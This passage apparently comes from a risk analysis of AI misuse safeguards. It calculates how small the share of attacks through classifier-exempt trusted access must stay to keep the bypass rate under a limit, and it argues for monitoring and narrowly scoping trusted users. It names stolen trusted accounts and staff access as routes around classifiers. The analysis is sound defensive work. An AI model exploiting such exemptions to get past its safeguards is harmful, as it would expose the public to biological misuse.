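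The trusted group can be a small source of risk only if very few attackers get into it. In the running example, suppose that general users get past the safeguards 2% of the time and trusted users have the full capability. If x is the share of attempts made with trusted access, the average bypass share is

b = (1 − x) × 2% + x × 100%

This stays within the 5.6% limit only if x is at most about 3.6%, or seven of the 200 attempts. Those seven include attempts by people who steal a trusted user's account and by staff and contractors who can use the model without its classifiers.

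The allowance of seven attempts assumes that all attackers gain equally from the model. Trusted users are likely to be scientists and security professionals, who know how to use what they learn. If ten skilled attackers account for half of the total uplift, as in one version of the example, a single attempt a year by one of them with trusted access would raise the expected deaths from 36 to about 124. Checking that someone is a qualified virologist shows that they could have a good reason to ask, but their expertise would also make them unusually dangerous if they intended harm. The developer therefore has to monitor trusted users as well as vet them, and give each one only the capabilities that their work requires.
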